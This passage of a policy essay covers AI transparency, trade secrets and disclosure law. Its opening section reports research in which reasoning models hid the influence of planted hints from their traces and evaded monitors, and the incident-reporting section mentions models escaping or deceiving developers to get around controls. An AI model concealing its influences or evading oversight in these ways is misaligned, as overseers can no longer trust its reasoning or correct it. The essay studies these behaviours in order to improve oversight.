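A model's trace may leave out something that influenced its answer, even though it looks like a record of the model's reasons. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Another suggested that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorised access to a computer system. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned that influence.

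Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and R1's in 39 percent. For the hint about unauthorised access, the figures were 41 and 19 percent, respectively. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched a planted hint. The model learned to follow these hints in more than 99 percent of cases. In five of six versions of the experiment, its traces mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

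These results may understate how useful traces are for harder tasks. A model can follow a professor's hint without reasoning, so it does not need to write about the hint. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models had much more difficulty hiding their aims from a monitor when a task was too hard to do without written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* also suggests that models are bad at deliberately shaping their traces. But a model can omit an influence without deliberately concealing it, and newer models may behave differently from those Chen's team tested.

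A trace is therefore better evidence of a problem than of its absence. Suppose the purchasing agent favours a supplier for an improper reason in 100 of 1,000 decisions, and the reason appears in the traces for 25 of them. An auditor who reads every trace will find those 25. Of the 975 decisions that look clean, 75 are still improper, so a clean trace lowers the chance that a decision was improper only from 10 percent to 7.7 percent.

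Chen and colleagues' method is also a good way to check a particular decision. If a supplier lost an order after three late deliveries, an auditor could run the agent 100 times with the supplier's actual delivery record and 100 times with a perfect one. If the agent chose the supplier 8 times in the first set and 64 times in the second, the late deliveries affected its choice, even if the trace did not mention them. The test would also give the supplier a counterfactual explanation based on the agent's behaviour. The auditor would need the exact inputs and the same version of the model, which the vendor may have withdrawn by then, so a useful logging rule would have to cover both.

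### What the purchasing agent's log would reveal

The log of one negotiation for motor controllers might contain the following entries.

| Log entry | What a rejected supplier could learn | What an auditor could check | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes of $44, $47 and $52; maximum price $50 | Its rivals' prices and the highest price it could charge next time | Whether the agent kept to its limit | What the manufacturer pays |
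| Supplier C delivered late 3 times out of 20 | A possible mistake to correct | Whether delivery records support the figure | Which supplier to avoid |
| C's saleswoman is ill; her deputy gives larger discounts late in the quarter | How the agent bargains with its staff | Whether the agent should have stored this | When to ask for a discount |
| An employee approved a $118,000 order after nine seconds | How closely people supervise the agent | Whether employees really review orders | How far the manufacturer relies on automation |

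An auditor needs nearly all of this. Someone who saw the approval in the last entry but not the nine seconds would conclude that the manufacturer's human oversight was working.

The rejected supplier needs much less information. Supplier C, which quoted $52, could reasonably ask about its delivery record, because it may be able to show that the manufacturer caused one of the three delays. Telling C what price would have changed the result is riskier. If the manufacturer says that the agent would have considered an offer of $50, it reveals its limit. If it says that an offer below $44 would have won, it reveals the winning quote, and suppliers who know each other's quotes may find it easier to keep prices high. The manufacturer could instead say that C's price was too high and that its three late deliveries also counted against it.

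C may have no legal right even to that. If it is a company, it cannot use the GDPR's right to explanation, which only individuals have. A sole trader might be able to, if the agent rejected her without human involvement and losing the order affected her seriously enough. As with Randy Braswell's business records, the result could depend on whether she had incorporated. Nannini and colleagues classify agents that process invoices as high-risk only if the agents assess creditworthiness, so the AI Act's right to explanation would probably not help with an ordinary purchase either. A public authority that bought the same controllers would normally have to give rejected bidders its reasons under European procurement law, but a private manufacturer would not have to unless a contract required it.

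The people named in the log have rights of their own, even though the decision was about a company. C's saleswoman could ask what the manufacturer holds about her, and information about her illness has special protection under the GDPR. Her deputy could ask for the note about discounts. The note is personal data about him, but it is also a useful part of the manufacturer's negotiating strategy, and he would stop giving the discounts if he read it. The manufacturer could not refuse him everything just by calling it a trade secret. Under the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an authority or court would have to decide how much he could see.

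A competitor has no comparable claim to the log, but it could learn the same things from a careless explanation, a leak or documents filed in a lawsuit. The manufacturer can limit how much is revealed by storing prices, personal details and approvals separately. An employee answering C's question about late deliveries would then not need to open the file containing the $50 limit.

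## How far the law lets governments force the disclosure of trade secrets

Keeping prices and approvals in separate files protects the pump manufacturer only while it can choose who opens them. If a legislature ordered it to publish the $50 limit, the manufacturer would need a legal ground for refusing. American companies usually argue that such an order takes their property without compensation or forces them to speak. Both arguments rest on the Constitution, so either can defeat a statute. European companies have weaker grounds, because they mostly have to show that a disclosure duty is disproportionate.

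### Monsanto and the promise of secrecy

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property protected by this rule. Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required before approving pesticides. The law let the EPA publish some of this data and use it to assess rivals' products. The Court reasoned that the right to exclude others is central to property, and that the owner of a trade secret loses this right once others have the information.

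Whether the government owed Monsanto anything depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted its data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | Nothing about secrecy | No taking |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | The EPA would not disclose data marked as trade secrets | A taking, if the EPA broke the promise without adequate compensation |
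| From October 1978 | The EPA could publish safety data and, on certain conditions, use data to assess rivals' products | No taking |

After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and could either accept them or sell its pesticides only abroad. Even for the middle period, the Court refused to block the law and told Monsanto to seek compensation instead. The property argument therefore often makes governments pay for disclosure but doesn't prevent it. If a regulator promised to keep the manufacturer's $100 limit on valves secret and then published it, the manufacturer might claim the $95,000 a quarter that it lost.

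The reasoning is somewhat circular, since a legislature could seemingly abolish any trade secret by announcing in advance that it would not respect it. *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) shows that courts may not allow this. A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to tell the state what they added to each brand, in order of quantity, and let the state publish the lists if this might reduce health risks. The companies had advance notice, but a federal appeals court blocked the law anyway. The lead opinion found that publication would destroy the value of recipes the companies had long kept secret, while the benefit to smokers was uncertain. It also questioned whether a state could demand a trade secret as a condition of selling a lawful product. No opinion won a majority, which weakens the case as a precedent.

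The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The government argued that farmers had accepted the loss of part of their raisin crop by choosing to sell raisins. The Court replied that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government grants, and that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A model that can find flaws in bank encryption seems closer to a pesticide than an agent that buys valves does, so legislators would have a stronger case for making developers disclose secrets about dangerous capabilities than about ordinary commercial ones.

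### What the first AI laws lead firms to expect

*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that a takings claim depends on how much secrecy a firm could reasonably expect when it developed the information. AB 2013, which California passed in September 2024, requires public summaries of training data for models released since January 2022. A developer that assembled a dataset in 2023 had no warning of this requirement, whereas one that does so in 2027 will have had years of notice. The claim is therefore strongest for older models, and it will matter less as developers replace them. Withdrawing an older model may not spare its developer from disclosure, because the law applies even to models no longer in regular use, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

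California's SB 53 creates the opposite expectation. By letting developers redact trade secrets, it gives them something like the promise of confidentiality that Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978. If California later published secrets that developers had given it in confidence, the state might have to pay for them. Changing the rule only for future reports would carry much less legal risk.

The first legislature to regulate a technology can thus make disclosure more expensive for its successors. A legislature that is unsure how much secrecy firms need would do better to promise secrecy for a fixed period, or to state at the outset that the promise does not cover safety failures. Firms would then know the terms before they invested. After *Reilly*, such notice helps the government but does not guarantee that it will win.

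### The right not to speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and companies can invoke it too. Courts use three main tests for laws that compel disclosure, and the choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and is not unduly burdensome |
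| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Other regulation of commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and restricts no more than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it |

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but he did not mention that they might owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to say so. *Central Hudson* (1980) concerned a New York ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity.

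A duty to say that an AI agent is an AI should pass the *Zauderer* test fairly easily. Duties that touch on political disputes are less likely to pass. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply the test to a California law that made anti-abortion pregnancy centres advertise state services that included abortion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. A law that made AI developers describe their models' political bias could also be vulnerable to challenge.

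Reporting requirements about prices and products are easier to defend. Oregon requires drug companies to explain large price increases to the state, which publishes much of what they report. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the law. It treated the reports as commercial speech, although they were not advertisements, and applied intermediate scrutiny. It also rejected the industry's claim that the law took its trade secrets. An application for a stay was pending in July 2026, according to a court brief by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026).

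*Stolfi* distinguishes reports to the government from statements that a company must make directly to the public. PPC Land explains that laws requiring such public statements generally face strict scrutiny unless the statements count as commercial speech. A confidential report on an agent therefore probably has a constitutional advantage as well as the commercial one, because the company does not have to speak to the public.

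The Ninth Circuit set another limit on November 9, 2026, when it ruled on two California climate laws. It let the state require companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But the court found two other duties likely to violate the First Amendment, namely reporting indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers, and publishing reports on climate-related financial risks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, called the decision a partial victory for the business groups that had sued. The first reports under the surviving duty were due the day after the ruling, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting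 to Proceed* (2026).

The outcome suggests that companies will find it harder to resist a duty to report measurable facts about themselves than a duty to publish forecasts or facts about others. For AI, reporting the energy used in a training run resembles the first duty, and publishing an assessment of catastrophic risk resembles the second. The comparison is imperfect because SB 53 concerns deaths and large-scale damage that a developer's own model might cause, while the climate law concerned financial risks to the reporting company. A court might well consider the state's interest in preventing deaths much stronger than its interest in disclosing financial risks.

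### What California requires about training data

AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the twelve topics on which developers of generative AI must publish a high-level summary. They include:

- who owns the datasets or where they came from, and how they serve the system's purpose;
- how many data points they contain, in ranges or estimates if the data keeps changing, and of what types;
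- whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data, and when it collected and first used it;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated.

The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but not small companies. It covers free and paid products, as well as firms that modify someone else's model, for example by retraining it, in a way that materially changes what it does. A vendor that trained an existing model further on purchasing correspondence and offered the resulting agent to the Californian public might therefore have to publish a summary, even though it built only a small part of the model.

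AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. California would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law, and the state's justice department has asked for money to do this. A developer therefore faces some risk if its summary is too short, but the law does not specify how detailed a "high-level" summary should be.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. The next day it published a general summary of its training data, which it said revealed no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would require more. In January xAI asked for a preliminary injunction against enforcement.

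The company argued that AB 2013 would take its trade secrets without compensation. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company said the summaries would give competitors "a roadmap" to its methods. It also argued that the law unconstitutionally compelled speech and was too vague to follow.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction. He found that xAI faced a real enough threat to bring the case, because California had not ruled out enforcement, but that the company had not shown it was likely to succeed on any of its claims.

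The property claim failed because xAI had not identified a distinctive dataset or cleaning method of its own. According to PPC Land, xAI conceded in its complaint that many companies' datasets overlap and argued only that the differences are valuable. Bloomberg Law quotes the judge's criticism of this "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) also cites the court's criticism of "generalized, abstract" pleading.

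Naming a secret in a public lawsuit could destroy it, but American courts can let a company describe its secrets in a sealed filing. The risk of disclosure is therefore a weak excuse for the details missing from xAI's case. xAI can still provide them later, so the judge's decision does not show that its datasets are unprotected.

xAI came closer to winning on free speech. Judge Bernal decided that AB 2013 makes companies speak directly to the public, which would normally trigger strict scrutiny under *Stolfi*. But he found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers choose between models, so he applied the *Central Hudson* test. He did not believe that training data could never help a customer. He was less sure whether California had demanded more than it needed, because neither side had yet produced much evidence on this. He therefore saw a "distinct possibility"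 that xAI would win on this claim, which falls short of the likelihood that an injunction requires.

The judge considered the vagueness claim premature. xAI had objected that the law did not define "dataset", but it used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the trial court paused its own proceedings. In its written arguments, the company said that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. Bonta called the summaries "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported, and the state pointed out that xAI had still not identified a particular secret it would have to publish.

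The two sides disagree most about which test the court should apply. xAI wants strict scrutiny. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which supports California, compares the summaries to ingredient labels and wants the court to use the more relaxed *Zauderer* test. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also supports relaxed review of laws that help accurate information about products reach the public, even though free-speech groups might be expected to side with the company resisting compelled speech.

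California has to argue that the summaries are detailed enough to help customers but too general to reveal secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published broad summaries. Sokhansanj observes that if the attorney general accepts these, xAI will find it harder to argue that compliance destroys trade secrets. But OpenAI's summary mostly groups its data into categories that many developers could also claim to use, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. A summary this general does little to help customers choose a model, so accepting it would strengthen California's case against the property claim but weaken its case against the speech claim.

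The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair because customers might find almost any fact about a product useful, including its recipe. By November 28 the court had not published a decision, and developers still had to comply with AB 2013.

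The court's reasoning could matter more than which side wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, could endanger SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois. A ruling based on property or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, expects California to win. He is not neutral, but the March ruling and *Stolfi* both support his view. A California win under intermediate scrutiny would still give companies more room to challenge later laws than a win under *Zauderer*.

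### Why European firms have fewer grounds to refuse

The EU Trade Secrets Directive mainly protects companies from people who steal or misuse their secrets. Under Article 3, disclosing a trade secret is lawful whenever EU or national law requires or allows it. Article 5 also protects people who reveal a secret while exercising their freedom of expression, or who expose wrongdoing to protect the general public interest.

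An employee who told a newspaper that the pump manufacturer's agent was fixing prices with rivals' agents could therefore have a defence in Europe. American federal law protects her more narrowly. It gives her immunity for reporting a suspected crime in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but not for telling a newspaper. Neither system would protect an employee who published the $50 limit merely to embarrass the firm.

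European companies still have some protection from the state. The Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to conduct a business, and any limit on these rights must be proportionate. Courts expect a company that relies on these rights to be specific, as Judge Bernal did. The drug company PTC Therapeutics tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical study report on one of the company's medicines. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that such reports are not presumed confidential. PTC had to show how releasing particular passages would harm it, and it had not.

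Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, to protect trade secrets. In July 2025 the European Commission published a template for the summary that settles many of the questions AB 2013 leaves open.

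A developer must name the main public datasets it used and list the top 10 percent of the website domains it collected data from, ranked by the amount of content. Smaller companies must list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Publishers learn much more from this list than from a phrase like "public internet data", but the owners of an unlisted site still would not know whether the developer had used their content.

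The template protects other information by requiring less detail. Developers must say whether they have licensed data from copyright holders, but not what they paid. They report the amount of training text as one of three ranges, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, trained on 14.8 trillion, would fall in the same range as a model trained on 50 trillion, so a rival could not use the summary to work out how much computing power either model took to train. Developers must also describe how they respected copyright and removed illegal content, but not how they selected text to improve their models.

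In Europe, new models have needed a summary since August 2025, while those already on the market have until August 2027. A clear template also leaves less to dispute in court, because a developer that objected to listing its domains could say exactly what it would have to reveal and why that would harm its business.

### How much protection firms need

The economic case for strong protection is that finding good data is expensive. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported xAI's warning that enforcement would "gut the AI industry". Suppose a developer spends $20 million testing 100 possible data sources, at $200,000 each, and finds 10 that improve its model. A rival that saw the list of 10 could confirm them for $2 million and save $18 million, so developers would have less reason to do the tests. But a rival that learned only that the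 developer used "licensed data" would save almost nothing. xAI's argument is a good reason to limit the detail in a summary, but it gives little support for having no summary at all.

Disclosure can also help attackers. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that an attacker could have altered 0.01 percent of a large image dataset for about $60. The dataset was a public list of web addresses, some of which had expired, so anyone could buy them and put new images there. A list of exact addresses is therefore riskier than a list of well-known websites. Yet researchers at Stanford used a similar public list in 2023 to discover that a dataset behind popular image generators linked to images of child sexual abuse. Outsiders could not have found these links if the list had been secret. When the risk of attack is serious, a developer can give the full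 list to vetted researchers and publish a shorter one.

Small firms have a more practical objection, which is that preparing a summary takes a larger share of their revenue. A $50,000 summary, for example, would take 5 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $1 million but a negligible share of OpenAI's. *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (Mullin, 2025), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made this objection to another Californian bill on training data. That bill would have made developers track individual copyrighted works, which is much harder than summarising datasets, so the objection applies less strongly to AB 2013. Small firms may also benefit from summaries when they buy models. A vendor choosing a model for its purchasing agent may learn from the summary whether it faces a copyright dispute. California could reduce the burden by copying Europe's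 shorter list for small developers.

Critics reply that companies claim secrecy too readily and officials rarely check. The best evidence again comes from the EPA. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that companies claimed some information was confidential in about 95 percent of their notices about new chemicals. The EPA challenged only about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of them. The agency may have picked the weakest claims, so most of the others could still have been valid. But a company that expects no challenge has little reason to be careful about what it marks as secret.

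In 2016 Congress required chemical companies to justify most confidentiality claims when they submit them, and required the EPA to review all claims about chemical identity and at least a quarter of the rest. Most claims now expire after ten years unless the company renews them. A similar rule for AI would need a much shorter period, because no company had built a modern large language model ten years ago.

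## Redactions, confidential reports and outside auditors

Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, developers decide for themselves which trade secrets to remove from the documents they publish, without the kind of official review that Congress imposed on chemical companies' secrecy claims. Developers also give some information only to the government, and Illinois will add a private auditor who can read passages that even the state may not see. Giving information to fewer people reduces the commercial harm from disclosure, but the public benefits only if those people understand what they read and act on it.

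### What a developer may remove

Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, a developer may redact (remove passages from) a published framework or model report where this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the full text for five years.

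Suppose a developer has invented a cheap way to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The developer might replace two pages of its report with a note that the removed pages describe a biological test that competitors could copy. Readers would learn that the test exists and that it was hidden for commercial reasons, but not whether it works well.

The developer does not have to send the full text to anyone. California's attorney general could probably subpoena it, since the developer must keep it for five years. But the attorney general would first need some reason to be suspicious, and the developer's own note about the redaction may be the only clue.

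The right to redact covers only published documents. Martinez (2025) warns that this could put developers in a difficult position, because they often use other companies' information under confidentiality agreements. The trade-secret ground also covers only the developer's own secrets, so it does not clearly protect an outside evaluator's method. The problem seems manageable, since SB 53 mostly requires summaries and companies can write exceptions for legal duties into future contracts.

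The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adopt the same grounds and the same five-year rule. New York may turn out to be stricter in practice, because its frameworks must describe the developer's precautions "in detail" and the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows the office in charge to require developers to submit their frameworks. The office could presumably ask for the full text.

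Earlier versions of these laws were stricter. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* describes a New York draft that gave the attorney general access to the unredacted safety plan and required outside audits. California's legislators planned to require audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

### Hattingh's proposed reforms

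*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), written while the state laws were still drafts, made two main criticisms of their redaction rules. The first is that a developer can lawfully hide facts that matter to safety. The biological test might be a valid trade secret, but the public might be unable to judge the model's risks without knowing how the test works.

The second criticism is that nobody checks whether a claimed trade secret is valid. Usually only a court can settle a doubtful case, so a developer that wants to hide something embarrassing can call it a trade secret and expect no challenge. Hattingh was partly reassured by the drafts outside California, which let attorneys general ask for the full text, but the redaction rules enacted in New York and Illinois do not give them that right.

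Fines alone are unlikely to stop developers from hiding embarrassing test results. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If a result would cost a developer $10 million in sales, the developer would be $9 million better off hiding it, even if the state was certain to fine it. A quick review that ended in publication would be a better deterrent, because the developer would lose most of those sales anyway.

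Hattingh proposes a public-interest exception under which a developer could not cite trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks and the developer's precautions. Public safety and national security would remain valid grounds for withholding information, so the developer would not have to publish anything that helped people make weapons. Legislators could also list items that always stay secret, such as a model's weights.

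Developers would send their redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who would enforce the exception. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to convey the information, and would then publish a revised document. In the example, the developer might keep the test method secret but publish how often the test had failed to detect a dangerous model.

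Developers might invest less in safety tests if competitors could copy them, but the loss would probably be small, because a developer would still benefit each time it used its own test, and wider use of a good test would make other companies' models safer. Publishing the techniques that make a model more capable would harm developers much more, but the public should rarely need those techniques to understand a risk.

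The phrase "reasonably inform" is also vague. Two honest lawyers could disagree about whether the public needs the test method or only its error rate. Hattingh accepts some vagueness because nobody can list in advance every fact that will matter to safety. But an attorney general's office would need technical staff to decide what the public needs to know, and it may struggle to hire them.

Developers could also respond by leaving information out of their frameworks. They have considerable freedom over what to include, and a developer that never mentions its biological test has nothing to redact. Hattingh cites this freedom as a reason the exception would not burden companies much, but it also means the exception might achieve little. With a redaction, readers can at least see that something is missing. The exception would therefore work best alongside more specific rules about what a framework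 must contain.

A developer could also argue, as Monsanto did, that forced publication takes its property. Hattingh therefore wanted the laws to include the exception from the start, but California's redaction rule, in force since January 2026, does not have one.

### Incident reports and risk summaries

Developers must report the most serious incidents to the state. In New York, the reports will go to a new Department of Financial Services office, which the law firm Wiley describes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the state opened a portal on November 10, 2026, and large developers must register there by January 1.

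| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that one occurred | Same as New York |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
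| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule that the agency accepts |
| First yearly summary of incidents for legislators | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in how long they run. If engineers find strong signs of an incident on the first of the month and confirm it on the eleventh, the report would be due in New York on the fourth. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on the eleventh and report as late as the twenty-sixth.

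The states define a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a model escapes and breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the developer may not have to report it. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The states will therefore hear about few near misses, although these could help them prevent a disaster.

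The federal government requires even less. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that federal law generally doesn't require developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it.

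If a federal agency introduces a reporting standard at least as strict as a state's, the state can let developers follow the federal standard instead. New York would still receive a copy of each report, but California might receive none, because its law does not require the federal standard to include reports to the state.

### Public-records requests

Journalists and competitors can often use public-records laws to obtain documents that companies send to the government. All three states exempt incident reports and internal-risk summaries from their public-records laws. New York's exemption appears to cite the wrong section. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) protects internal-risk reports made under section 1421, but section 1422 contains the duty to submit them. A court would probably overlook the mistake.

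State officials may also pass incident reports to the federal government. A state exemption does not bind a federal agency, so the federal Freedom of Information Act would then apply. That act has its own exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which the Supreme Court broadened in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop received through the food-stamp programme, and the department refused to say. Courts had required since the 1970s that the government show publication was likely to cause substantial competitive harm, and a trial judge found that the likely harm was not substantial. The Supreme Court rejected this test by six votes to three, holding that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually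 keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private.

A federal agency could therefore promise a developer secrecy and later withhold its report without proving that disclosure would help a competitor. Stephen Breyer, one of three justices who partly dissented, would have also required that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's business. He worried that companies and officials tend to treat as secret everything they are not forced to disclose.

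To be exempt, information must still be commercial or financial, and a plain account of how a model injured someone might not be. A 2016 amendment also requires the agency to foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects before withholding the information. Courts have disagreed since *Argus Leader* about how much this requirement adds.

### Sharing New York's reports with other states

Most states have no law like New York's and will not receive these reports directly, but New York's law already lets the office pass incident reports and internal-risk summaries to other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sending them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan is particularly concerned about internal models, which can be more advanced than public ones and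 sometimes run with fewer safeguards.

But the law protects those copies only from requests under New York's public-records statute. If another state received a report and had no similar exemption, a competitor could request it there. New York could limit sharing to states with adequate protection, though this might exclude some that need the information.

Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. If 50 states each had a 1 percent chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. New York could reduce the risk by letting officials read reports without downloading them. It could also leave out details that other states do not need, such as how the developer trained the model.

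### Article 78 of the AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary. Gauci argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that this favours companies. The Act does not define "strictly necessary", so an authority may have to fight for access to a document, and a company can delay an investigation by claiming that the document is secret.

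Gauci probably overstates the problem. Article 78 governs how officials request and handle information, and does not give companies a general right to withhold it from them. Under it, confidentiality must not hinder effective enforcement. Other articles let national authorities examine the source code of high-risk systems in some circumstances, and let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models with the help of independent experts. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice gave authorities and courts the final decision on what a company may keep secret, although the case concerned data protection law.

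The Act provides no quick way to settle a dispute over access. Gauci would give companies 30 days to justify a claim of secrecy. If a company could not do so, the authority could examine the material in a secure setting. This seems fair, because the deadline would not expose the secret to competitors. The authority would also need experts who could understand the material, and Gauci suggests using the scientific panel the Act already created.

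In competition cases, European courts can also use a confidentiality ring, which allows only named people to read a sensitive document. If a supplier sued the pump manufacturer for fixing prices, the supplier's outside lawyers and experts could examine the purchasing agent's activity log. They could tell the court what they found but not tell their client about the $50 price limit.

### How chemical law and workplace rules override secrecy

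American chemical law goes further than SB 53 because the government can reject a company's secrecy claim and can sometimes publish even a valid secret. Under the 2016 reforms, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) normally has 90 days to decide on a claim it must review. If it rejects the claim, it notifies the company, which usually has 30 days to go to court before the EPA releases the information. The law gives health and safety studies much less protection than other information. The EPA must also disclose a secret if necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk.

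Hattingh's proposals closely resemble these rules, so they would not radically change American law. But a developer could release a model, redact its report and replace the model before a 90-day review ended. A state could have developers submit their redactions before release, or it could review the most important redactions first.

Workplace rules deal with urgent cases better. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration lets a chemical manufacturer leave a secret ingredient off a product's safety sheet if the sheet still describes the dangers and notes the omission. In a medical emergency, if the person treating a worker decides that the ingredient's name is necessary for treatment, the manufacturer must reveal it immediately and can ask for a confidentiality agreement afterwards.

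When there is no emergency, a doctor or other health professional must ask in writing, explain why other information is not enough and agree to keep the secret. Workers and their representatives can ask too. If the manufacturer refuses, it must give its reasons in writing within 30 days, and the person who asked can take the dispute to the agency.

A similar rule could help a hospital if an AI agent disrupted its computers. The vendor would have to reveal the agent's instructions and permissions at once, and the hospital's engineers would sign a confidentiality agreement later. The comparison is weaker if those engineers work for a security company that sells competing agents, because doctors rarely compete with solvent manufacturers. An AI rule might therefore need a list of approved responders who have no such conflict.

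### The fight over trading code

In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed rules for automated trading. The rules would have required firms to keep their source code and let the Commission and the Justice Department inspect it on request, without a subpoena. Regulators could then have investigated a sudden market crash more quickly.

Trading firms objected strongly, because a competitor that obtained the code could copy their strategies or trade against them. They also doubted that the government could keep it safe. Earlier that year, the government had revealed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. In 2016, the Commission offered a compromise that would have required staff to get a subpoena or a vote by the commissioners to see the code. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a commissioner, opposed this too. The Commission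 adopted neither version and withdrew the proposal in 2020.

The firms opposed a fairly small change, since regulators could already obtain source code with a subpoena. They objected mainly to officials having routine access without an independent check. AI developers would probably resist routine access to model weights for the same reasons. Regulators might do better to test a model on the developer's own computers, where they could learn how it behaves without storing a copy.

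### What Illinois auditors will see

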